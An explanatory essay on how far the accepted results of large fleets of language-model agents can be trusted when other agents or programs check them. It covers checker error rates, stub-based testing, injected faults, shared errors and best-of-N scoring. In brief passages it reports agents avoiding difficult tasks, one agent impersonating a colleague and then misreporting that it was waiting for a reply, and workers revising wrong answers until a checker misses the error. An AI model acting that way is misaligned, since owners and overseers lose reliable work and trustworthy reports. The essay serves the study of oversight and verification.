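# How reliable are large fleets of language-model agents on hard problems when their work is adversarially checked?

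## The question and its terms

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works through a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running code or opening a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Suppose someone sets a fleet of a hundred agents to work on one hard problem, each agent has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of solving it, and every agent submits an answer. On average, one answer will be right and ninety-nine will be wrong, and some of the wrong ones will be long and plausible. A second set of agents therefore reads the answers, with instructions to reject the bad ones. The project's owner then receives an answer that survived, or a message that none did. It is an open question how far the owner can trust a surviving answer, and whether that trust should rise or fall as the fleet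 grows and the problems get harder.

The question stopped being hypothetical in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours on the Euler equations of fluid flow, while a group of some 10,000 worked on the related Navier–Stokes equations. Smaller fleets are already a commercial product. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature that lets subscribers run tens to hundreds of agents in one session. Nobody can read everything these fleets write. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the Navier–Stokes result, and a person reading one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about ten months to read them all. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is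 enough. With a fleet, people mostly have to rely on other agents or programs to check the work.

### The path of a candidate result

Each of the hundred agents in the example is a *worker*, an agent that produces candidate results such as a proof step, a code change or a research finding. A *fleet* is a hundred or more workers running on one project under common coordination, which divides the work among them. A *checker* is a program, test suite, agent or panel of agents that accepts or rejects candidates.

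*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a candidate passes from one to the other. The system it presents translated a graduate textbook on combinatorics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The system used about 30,000 agents over a week, but not all at once.

An agent first reads a chapter and writes its definitions and theorems in Lean, leaving the proofs blank. The important theorems go onto a shared task list. A worker receives one theorem and tries to prove it on its own copy of the project, so that unfinished attempts don't affect other workers. It then submits the change as a candidate, which two reviewing agents read independently. One compares the Lean statement with the textbook, and the other checks the code's quality. Each can approve the candidate, ask for corrections or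 reject it, and a single rejection stops it. The system also tests whether the change fits into the main copy of the project and whether the whole project still compiles. If either test fails, the change goes back to the worker with a description of the problem. A candidate that passes every check waits in a queue and then merges into the main copy, where later workers can use it in their own proofs.

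Other fleets put the checks elsewhere. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project whose unit of work was a "card", which held one theorem statement and, later, its accepted proof. Agents usually checked that the statement was true before work on its proof began. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a looser arrangement at the software company Cursor, where planning agents create tasks, workers complete them and push their changes straight to the shared code, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin's team had tried adding an agent for quality control but dropped it because it held up the work. When all the workers attack the same problem, as in the opening example, there is little to merge, and the system picks one of the answers that survived checking.

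Checking in most of these fleets is adversarial to some degree. *Adversarial verification* means that the checker's task is to find a reason to reject the result. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends using a separate agent for this, because Anthropic's model Claude tends to prefer its own findings when judging them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, warns, "A verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it". Failing to break a claim is only weak evidence for it if the verifier was not very good or shared the worker's misunderstanding.

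A *mechanical checker* is a program whose verdict does not depend on a language model's judgement, such as Lean or a suite of software tests. Lean can establish that a proof proves the given statement, but not that the statement is the intended one, which is why Gloeckle and colleagues had an agent compare statements with the book. Tests cover only the cases that their writer thought of.

Much of the work people would like to give to fleets has no mechanical checker for the whole result. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a report may require tracing its claims to their sources, recomputing its figures and interpreting requirements scattered over several files. The checker for that kind of work is usually another language-model agent.

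### Errors of the checker

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong candidate, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false rejection*. A phone with face recognition makes the first error when it unlocks for a stranger and the second when it refuses its owner. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. A checker's makers can usually lower one rate by moving a threshold, but this raises the other. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that a good compromise for phones is to let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the owner once in 100,000.

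An adversarial checker should be judged by how often it rejects right answers as well as how often it accepts wrong ones. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well models write checking programs, warns against counting only false acceptances. A checker that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer, but it is useless. In the opening example, the hundred workers produce about one right answer between them, so a checker that rejects that answer wastes the whole run.

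Two further measures describe the combined output of the fleet and its checkers. The *precision of accepted results* is the share of accepted results that are correct. *Yield* is the share of tasks for which the fleet delivers a correct, accepted result. If a fleet attempts thirty tasks and delivers accepted results for only three, all of them correct, it has perfect precision and a yield of one in ten. Whether that is good depends on the purpose. A company looking for promising leads may accept poor precision, but a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem cannot.

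A low false acceptance rate doesn't guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on how many right and wrong candidates arrive. Suppose the phone's owner leaves it in a busy station, and 20,000 strangers try it for every attempt the owner makes. The lock's false acceptance rate hasn't changed, but the phone now opens for strangers more often than for its owner.

### Three meanings of "does it scale?"

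People who ask whether a fleet scales may want to know whether its infrastructure works, whether the fleet finds an answer, or whether an accepted answer is right. A yes to one is weak evidence for the others.

The machinery consists of the queues, locks, retries, merging and logging that let many agents work at once. Lin describes an early design in which agents claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from taking the same one. Some agents held the lock too long and others never released it, so most of the fleet was left waiting. Such faults don't depend on the quality of the agents' answers, so engineers can look for them without a language model. They do this with a *plumbing test*, which usually replaces the agents with *deterministic workers*, programs that return a fixed, known output for each input.

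A technical failure can be mistaken for a verdict. If a checking agent crashes before it examines a claim, a poorly designed system might record the claim as rejected or let it through. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, when a service limit or an error keeps the agents from checking a claim, the research report lists it as unverified rather than refuted.

The fleet has found an answer if at least one worker produces a correct candidate, even if nobody recognises it. More workers help as long as they do not all try the same thing. Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that repeated attempts at a task often contain correct claims, but that it is hard to know which ones to trust.

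The last term to consider is the accepted answer. Lin describes a case where a fleet had finished its work but its correctness was not yet settled. Agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. The result was passing the company's automated tests, but Lin said it "still needs careful review".

In the opening example, the run can end in several ways even if the machinery never fails. The fleet may find the right answer, which the checkers may then accept or reject. The fleet may find no right answer, in which case the checkers can at best reject everything and report that there is no answer. Or the checkers may accept a wrong answer, perhaps when the fleet has also found the right one. The owner cannot tell an accepted wrong answer from a right one by looking at what arrives, because both carry the same approval.

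### Size, difficulty and length

Adding workers produces more right candidates but also more wrong ones, each of which the checker might mistakenly accept. If the new workers are as good as the old, the ratio of right to wrong stays the same, but more errors get through. In a project whose parts depend on one another, a single error may be enough to spoil the rest. Mathematics faced the volume problem long before AI. A prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The first correct proof came in 1995.

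Those 621 people made their mistakes separately, but agents that run on the same model with similar instructions tend to act alike, so when one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. A *shared error* is a mistake that several workers or checkers make on the same item because they have something in common. Zhang and colleagues give the example of three attempts to find a company's revenue. Two take 100 million from a draft report and the third takes 120 million from the final one, so a checker can see that the answers disagree and look into why. All three also label the figure as dollars, when the source gives it in euros. Comparing the answers won't reveal that mistake, and adding more workers who agree on dollars would only make the wrong currency seem more likely to be right.

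On harder problems, a larger share of the answers a checker receives are wrong. If ninety workers in a hundred are right, a careless checker does limited damage, because most of what it accepts is correct anyway. On the opening problem, nearly everything the same checker receives is wrong. The checker may also become less accurate as problems get harder. A fleet working at the edge of what AI can do probably already uses the strongest model available, so there is no stronger one to judge the results. Human experts have trouble checking hard material too. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap.

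In a long task, an early mistake can affect many later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable for anyone who believed that Alex had received the message.

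In a fleet, one agent can keep a false assumption in its memory and pass it to another as an established fact. Finished work can then depend on that assumption and still look sound. A checker that sees only the latest step will compare it with notes that already contain the mistake, so it may miss the error.

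## What tests with deterministic workers show

A team can use deterministic workers to test most of a fleet's machinery before paying for any language-model agents. These tests find serious faults, but they can't show how often a real fleet's accepted answers are right, because the tester decides in advance which answers will be wrong.

### A hundred stubs and a queue

Programmers often test one part of a system by replacing the parts around it with stand-ins called mocks or stubs. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a mock language model with the same interface as the real one, which returns whatever the tester has specified. The mock replies instantly and behaves the same way every time. With a real model, a test may pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

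Suppose a team wants to test a system for 100 workers. It writes 1,000 small tasks, such as replacing a particular line in a file, and stores the correct output for each. Then it starts 100 stubs. Each stub claims a task from the queue, waits about as long as an agent would take, and submits the stored output. The system merges the change into the shared copy and marks the task finished. The stub then claims another task.

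Once this works, the tester causes failures at chosen moments. One stub crashes just after it claims a task. Another takes a lock and stalls for an hour. A third submits the same result twice, and two more change the same line at the same moment. The tester knows how the system should respond to each failure. For example, the system should give the crashed stub's task to another worker and take the lock back from the stalled stub after a time limit.

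At the end, the tester counts the tasks that no stub finished and the tasks that two stubs claimed at once. The tester also compares the shared files with the expected ones to find bad merges, and measures how long the system took to recover from each crash. Every stub returned a correct output, so any error in the final files must come from the system that runs the stubs.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe starting 11 coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider. Three crashed from connection errors. To study the problem, they built a mock server that imitated a provider's usage limits and faults, and mock agents that made a series of requests and crashed at the first error they could not recover from. All the mock agents finished when five ran together, but at least 72% crashed in trials with ten or more. When the requests went through HiveMind,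 a program that spaces them out and retries the failed ones, no more than 18% crashed. The team also switched off HiveMind's features one at a time and found that retrying failed requests mattered most. Without it, seven of 11 agents crashed. Using live agents would have made these comparisons far more expensive and the faults harder to control.

The mock version of the original incident killed eight of the 11 uncoordinated agents, while the real incident had killed three. The complete HiveMind system lost two agents in one trial of that scenario and none in another, so a tester who injects faults at random needs to repeat the test many times before trusting a percentage.

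### Failures that had nothing to do with intelligence

Large fleets do break down for mechanical reasons. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes Anthropic's preparations for a run of 1,000 agents that wrote proofs in Lean. At first the agents shared one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. The team had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The team then gave each agent its own small virtual machine and had the agents claim tasks through a database that could handle 1,000 agents writing at once.

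A plumbing test could have revealed the limit only if the stubs used as much memory and disk space as real agents, perhaps by compiling Lean files. A stub that waits and then returns a stored answer uses almost no memory or disk space, so a hundred of them would probably have run on one machine without trouble.

Cursor's lock failure was more complicated. Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, and that the lock on the shared task file was a bottleneck even when it worked correctly. Agents also failed while holding the lock, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it. A tester can program stubs to do each of these things, but only after anticipating them.

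Lin's team replaced the lock with a rule that any agent could read the file, but could change it only if no other agent had changed it since its last read. This was sturdier, but the agents then began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead, so work went on for long periods without progress. Tests with stubs would not have shown this, because a stub takes whatever task it is programmed to take.

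A mechanical fault can look like bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues examined a public collection of failed agent runs that included 58 by Magentic-One, a team of agents under a coordinator. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the coordinator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The collection's labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these failures. A stub that returned the same error message would have exposed the fault almost at once. This is a good reason to test the software with stubs first, since researchers may otherwise blame agents for mistakes they did not make.

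### Comparing answers

Conventional computing also has a way to catch wrong answers without knowing the right ones. BOINC is software that lets scientists run calculations on volunteers' computers. It had about 700,000 participating devices when Anderson (2019) described it in *BOINC*. Some machines have faulty hardware, and some owners cheat. Unless a project has a better check, the server can send each job to two unrelated computers. If their outputs agree, it accepts them. If not, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough outputs agree or it reaches a limit.

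The method works because the same program should produce the same output from the same input. Two healthy machines will agree, and two unrelated faulty ones are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. However, processors round numbers in slightly different ways, so a project may accept small differences or send both copies of a job to machines that are known to compute identically. If most jobs have the same answer, as they might in a search for prime numbers, two cheats could also agree by returning that answer every time without doing any work. To catch this, Anderson suggests that the program should also output something that depends on the intermediate steps.

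With language models, two healthy workers often disagree. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, had six models carry out 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a travel booking service and a file system. When the same model did the same task twice without injected faults, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the most consistent model and 41.7% for the three least consistent. Kraishan used a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random, but Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note that model output is not exactly reproducible even with the randomness turned off. A mismatch also does not mean that either answer is wrong, since two correct proofs of a theorem can take completely different routes.

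Agreement is also hard to interpret, because workers can share an error. BOINC's comparison catches a faulty machine, but it would not catch a bug in the scientists' program, because every machine would return the same wrong result and the server would accept it. When a hundred workers run on the same language model, a systematic error in that model resembles a bug in the shared program. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma, or supporting result, that both the agent proposing a proof and its verifier accept.

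### The tester chooses the error rates

A plumbing test can include wrong answers. Suppose the stubs answer 5% of 1,000 tasks wrongly, and a stub checker catches 90% of the wrong answers and accepts all the right ones. Fifty wrong answers reach the checker and five get through, so 99.5% of the accepted results are correct. That figure follows from the two rates the tester chose, so it doesn't measure the fleet's reliability. If the tester had set the checker to catch half of the errors, 25 would have got through. The test can show that the system discards rejected answers and reassigns the tasks, but not how often a real worker errs or a real checker notices.

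Preset error rates are sensible for other purposes, such as comparing schedulers. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) uses a simulator to compare ways of assigning tasks to agents. Each attempt fails with a probability fixed beforehand, and every method faces the same failures, so the comparison is fair. The results show which scheduler performs best, but not how often agents fail.

The tester chooses the workers' error rates and also whether they make their mistakes on the same tasks, which matters too. Suppose two fleets answer yes-or-no questions. Three workers answer each question, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Every worker in both fleets is wrong on 5% of the questions. In fleet A, each worker errs on its own random 5%, while in fleet B, all the workers err on the same 5%.

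The majority in fleet A is wrong only when at least two of the three workers are wrong. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³. The total is 0.00725, or about 0.7%. In fleet B, the three workers are always right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong on 5% of the questions. On 10,000 questions, fleet A would deliver about 73 wrong answers and fleet B 500. With five workers per question, fleet A's error rate falls to about 0.1%, while fleet B's stays at 5%.

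Fleets A and B both pass the same test of the coordination software. Their workers claim tasks, crash and recover in the same way, and the software counts the votes correctly every time. The tester could program the deterministic workers to err like fleet A or fleet B, and would get 0.7% or 5%, respectively. Only experiments with real models can show which fleet a real one more closely resembles.

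### Stubs that make mistakes

A tester can make the test more like a real fleet in stages, first by adding random errors to the stubs, then by replacing the stubs with recordings of real model output, and finally by using live models, on easy tasks before hard ones.

Besides bad reasoning, stubs with fixed outputs also leave out the variation in a model's requests when it retries. Many systems guard against accidental repeats by giving each request a key and ignoring a second request with the same key. This works with a stub because it sends exactly the same request each time. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model rewrites its request from scratch, and the new version may differ enough that the key no longer matches. The system could then carry out the same action twice.

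Injecting random errors tests how the system responds to bad results. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, malformed outputs and outdated information, at rates the experimenters set. Its main test uses faults the system can detect. Plausible wrong outputs that trigger no error message need a separate test.

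Engineers sometimes call these two kinds of fault loud and quiet. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that serve language models, defines a loud failure as one that ordinary monitoring can detect, such as a crash or an error code. A quiet failure, which the catalogue calls silent, passes every standard health check even though the task has gone wrong. Loud failures get fixed because they set off alarms, but quiet ones tend to remain. Quiet failures are also underrepresented in bug reports, so a tester who lists faults from past reports will probably include too few of them.

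Kraishan measured how much the difference matters to agents. In each trial, one of the agent's tools went wrong once. It timed out, disappeared, rejected a request because of a renamed setting, or returned a plausible but false value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a false value. Even the lower figure may overstate how well agents detect false values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly. Telling two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were weaker than those in the largest fleets of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those fleets.

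A crashing stub is easy to detect. It is harder to detect a proof that compiles but proves the wrong statement, or a false figure in a report. A fleet could recover from every crash in a test with stub workers and still accept most of these less visible errors.

### Are injected errors enough?

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers use fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately, because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The same method might also measure how well a fleet checks its work. The tester would replace the stub checker with the real one, plant 1,000 errors at random in correct work, and count how many the checker accepts. This is a much better test than one with a stub checker, because the tester no longer chooses the checker's success rate. The tester also knows where every planted error is, which is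 rarely true of natural mistakes.

However, the result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. If all the planted faults had been of that kind, the grader would have caught none. Planting faults was still useful, because it exposed a weakness that also affected unaltered runs. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker found nine in which the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result it needed.

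*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that check medical notes against consultation transcripts. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and recorded how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight judge designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Realistic omissions were also difficult to create. Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed review. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

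Planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, even when the two look alike. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on worked solutions with planted mistakes, each followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. They showed each model a partial solution that ended in an error. On small Sudoku puzzles, one model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones, which came from a version of the model that had trained on correct solutions. On multiplication, another model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, although the team's error generator could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of that model's natural errors.

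Wu and colleagues think context explains the difference. A model makes its own errors in particular situations, while the planted ones appeared at random places. One model's recognition rate on multiplication fell only from 100% to 78%. These were small models that had learned to recognise errors from artificial examples, so the experiment doesn't predict how a strong checker would perform. It does show that planted errors can closely match natural ones in form and still give a misleading score.

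A list of planted errors also goes out of date. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a working agent system through 22 incidents in which an error signal existed but did not reach a person in a usable form. Such failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the defences improved, each in a new form.

Random injection also has a weakness for testing a whole fleet. If the tester plants errors in each worker's output separately and at random, the workers err independently, as in fleet A, so the test leaves out the shared errors that make fleet B dangerous.

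### Recordings of real models

Recordings solve part of this problem because they contain mistakes that a model actually made. Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, records what passes between an agent's model, its tools and the surrounding code, and can play it back. If everything comes from the recording, the run repeats exactly and needs no model calls, but only the code that connects the recorded steps actually executes.

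Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the safety rules in a set of tools. Full replay detected none of them, because the altered tools never ran. When they ran the tools live and replayed only the model's first response, they detected 51. Most of the others were impossible to detect with those recordings, each of which covered a single input. The model responses were simulated, so the experiment tested the replay method, not any real model's behaviour.

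The most useful test for a fleet would be to record the candidates of many real workers and give them to a live checker. If someone knows which candidates are wrong, this measures the checker's false acceptance rate on natural errors. If the recordings come from separate runs on the same tasks, they also preserve any tendency of the workers to fail together, so the tester can see whether the fleet is more like A or B. Replaying one recording a hundred times would not show this, because it would create a hundred identical workers.

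However, a recorded worker cannot respond to anything new. If the live checker rejects a proof that passed in the original run, the recording contains no second attempt. Chronicle stops with an error when a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording. Replay can therefore test one round of checking, but not the exchange in which a worker revises its answer until the checker accepts it. During that exchange, a worker may correct the mistake or merely find a version in which the checker misses it.

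### Live models

Some teams use a language model as the stand-in. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) tests a coordinating system with mock agents that each make a single model call and receive the correct data in their instructions, so they don't have to find the answer themselves. Because their wording varies as a real agent's would, the test can show whether the coordinator phrases its requests well and handles the replies. The paper does not treat the test as a substitute for trials with live agents.

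The next step is to test live workers on easy tasks. Imbue's *A case study in testing with 100+ of Claude agents in parallel* (2026) describes giving each agent one small test function to run, debug and improve, then combining the results. A trial like this includes the behaviour that surprised Lin's team, such as agents forgetting to release a lock. It also shows the real cost and machine load.

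Easy tasks are a poor test of a checker because workers get too few of them wrong. If workers get 99% of 1,000 tasks right, the checker sees only ten wrong answers. If it accepts one of those, its actual false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Mistakes on easy tasks may also be easier to spot than mistakes on hard ones. And easy tasks can't reveal whether a fleet avoids difficult work, as Cursor's did.

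Only live models working on hard tasks make the relevant mistakes at realistic rates. Tests with deterministic workers do not imitate most of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their origins. Forty began with a wrong decision, 25 with something an agent had made up, and only eight with a fault in a tool's interface or the outside environment. The teams of agents were small and a language model did the tracing, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

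The difficulty at this stage is knowing which answers are wrong. With stubs, the tester has the correct output for every task, but when a fleet works on an open problem, there may be no way to tell whether the checker was right to accept an answer. The tester can avoid this by choosing hard problems with known solutions that the model has not seen in training, or problems where a program such as Lean can check the result.

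## Calculations of how errors pass a checker

Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how many of a fleet's accepted results will be right, given measured or guessed error rates for its workers and checkers.

### The same checker on two problems

Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong candidates and rejects 10% of right ones. It receives 10,000 candidates for a fairly easy problem, and half of them are right. It accepts 4,500 of the 5,000 right candidates and 100 of the 5,000 wrong ones, so about 98% of what it accepts is right.

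The same checker then receives 10,000 candidates for a hard problem, and only 1% of them are right. It accepts 90 of the 100 right candidates and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of the 288 accepted candidates, or about 31%, are right. The checker's error rates are the same as before, but it now receives 99 wrong candidates for every right one.

The same calculation works for any rates. If p is the share of candidates that are right, a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate, then

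precision = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are right and pass the check. The denominator is that share plus the share that are wrong and pass.

Odds often make this calculation easier. This checker accepts 90% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones, a ratio of 45 to 1. On the hard problem, the odds that a candidate is right are therefore 1 to 99 before checking and 45 to 99 once it is accepted, which is the same 31%. Most accepted results will be right only if more than one candidate in 46 is right before checking.

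On hard problems, reducing false acceptances helps much more than reducing false rejections. If the checker never rejected a right answer, its precision on the hard problem would rise only from 31% to 34%. Halving the false acceptance rate instead would raise it to 48%. To reach 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in 1,000 wrong candidates, and to reach 99%, no more than about one in 11,000.

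A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate, but it improves precision only if the acceptance rate for right answers falls by a smaller proportion. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) tested reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, on problems that a small model solved less than 30% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the best reward model accepted 54% of right answers at a threshold that let through 5% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 11. At a threshold that let through 1% of wrong answers, it accepted only 15% of right ones, a ratio of 15. The false acceptance rate fell by four fifths, but the odds that an accepted answer was right improved by less than half. On graduate-level science questions, the same reward model accepted 3% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so an answer was less likely to be right if the model accepted it. Stronger checkers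 may do far better, but a low false acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they do.

### More workers

Suppose 100 workers try the hard problem independently, each with a 1% chance of being right, and the same checker reads every answer. The chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − 0.99 × 0.02)^100, or about 86%. The chance that it accepts at least one right answer is about 60%, so it will often accept both right and wrong answers.

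If the system returns the first answer that the checker accepts, adding workers makes the system more likely to return an answer but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

| Workers | At least one worker is right | The system returns an answer | A returned answer is right | The system returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 31% | 8% |
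| 100 | 63% | 95% | 31% | 30% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 31% | 31% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general rule behind the last column. The chance of returning a right answer is the precision multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. Adding workers can raise the chance of acceptance to 100%, but it can't raise the chance of returning a right answer above the precision. With 1,000 workers, the fleet has almost certainly found the right answer, but the system still returns a wrong one about two times in three.

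The outcome is worse if no worker can solve the problem (p = 0), because 100 workers still have an 87% chance of getting a wrong answer past the checker. The owner would rather be told that the fleet found nothing, but a large fleet with this checker would rarely report that.

A single worker can also get a wrong answer past the checker by revising it until it is accepted. If each wrong version had an independent 2% chance of passing, a worker that submitted 50 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Limiting the number of resubmissions therefore matters for the same reason as limiting the number of workers.

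### Repeated attempts in practice

Work on small programming tasks had already shown the ceiling on repeated attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find out which accepted programs were correct. Some wrong programs passed the short tests, and further attempts could not remove that risk. So a weak model with repeated attempts cannot match a single attempt by a strong model if the strong model's accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct.

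They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they tested this way, even if computing was free. Part of the reason is that the ceiling falls with more attempts when tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks soon get an accepted answer and drop out, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. The table above doesn't include this effect because it assumes a single problem or many equally hard ones.

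Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of how wrong programs pass tests, with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy and the rest as hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a right program on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time. If earlier attempts fail, a program that passes on the second attempt is right 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third is right 42% of the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

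When problems differ in difficulty, a fleet is also less likely to find the answer than its average success rate suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems on 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

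The checker's false acceptance rate also depends on the workers. For 17 models on one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models are wrong more often. Both findings can hold because the second rate is a share of accepted programs, not of wrong ones, and a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every right program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors, 97% of its accepted programs are right. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its errors accepted, the figure is 88%.

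A team that upgrades its workers therefore can't assume that the old checker will catch the new workers' mistakes at the old rate. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two workers. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each worker, so that the reward model accepted 90% of each worker's right answers. A team can sometimes adjust its checker in this way, but an ordinary test suite has no threshold to adjust.

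When a fleet has many tasks, accepting a wrong answer also ends the search for a right one. Bae simulated a system that tries tasks in turn and removes each one when the checker accepts an answer. On one hard set of problems, concentrating on tasks that a related model had already solved raised the share of solved tasks by about 11 percentage points with a perfect checker. The gain was about 7 points when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and less than one point when it accepted 5%. At 5%, a task that the model can never solve has a 56% chance of being removed with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

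### Choosing the highest score

Many systems score every candidate and return the one with the highest score, rather than any answer that passes. The highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, so this method is less safe than it sounds. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top answer will score about 12.5 points too high on average, or about 19 points too high if there are 10,000 answers. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies the size of a typical error by the expected maximum of N random draws. If the answers differ in quality, the overestimate is smaller, because less of the winner's lead comes from luck.

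Inflated scores do harm mainly when they put a wrong answer first. This can happen in a large pool of answers because the scores of wrong answers may vary more than those of right ones. For example, suppose right answers score 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and wrong answers score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. With one answer of each kind, the right one scores higher about 94% of the time. With ten of each, the best right answer typically scores about 78 and the best wrong one about 68. But with 1,000 of each, the best right answer scores about 86 and the best wrong one about 89.

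On a hard problem, this happens much sooner. If only one of 100 answers is right, the right answer will score about 70, while the best of the 99 wrong answers will score about 80.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that if the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the chance of choosing a right answer eventually falls towards zero as candidates are added. The paper estimates that the best wrong score catches up with the best right score at about exp[d² / (2v²)] candidates, where d is the gap between the two averages and v is the gap between the two standard deviations. The estimate is rough. For the scorer above it gives about 60 candidates, but the true figure is several hundred if half the answers are right. It does show that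 the best wrong score catches up sooner when the averages are closer together or the spreads are further apart.

Real reward models often have this pattern. When Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems, right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases, accuracy rose with the first few candidates and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

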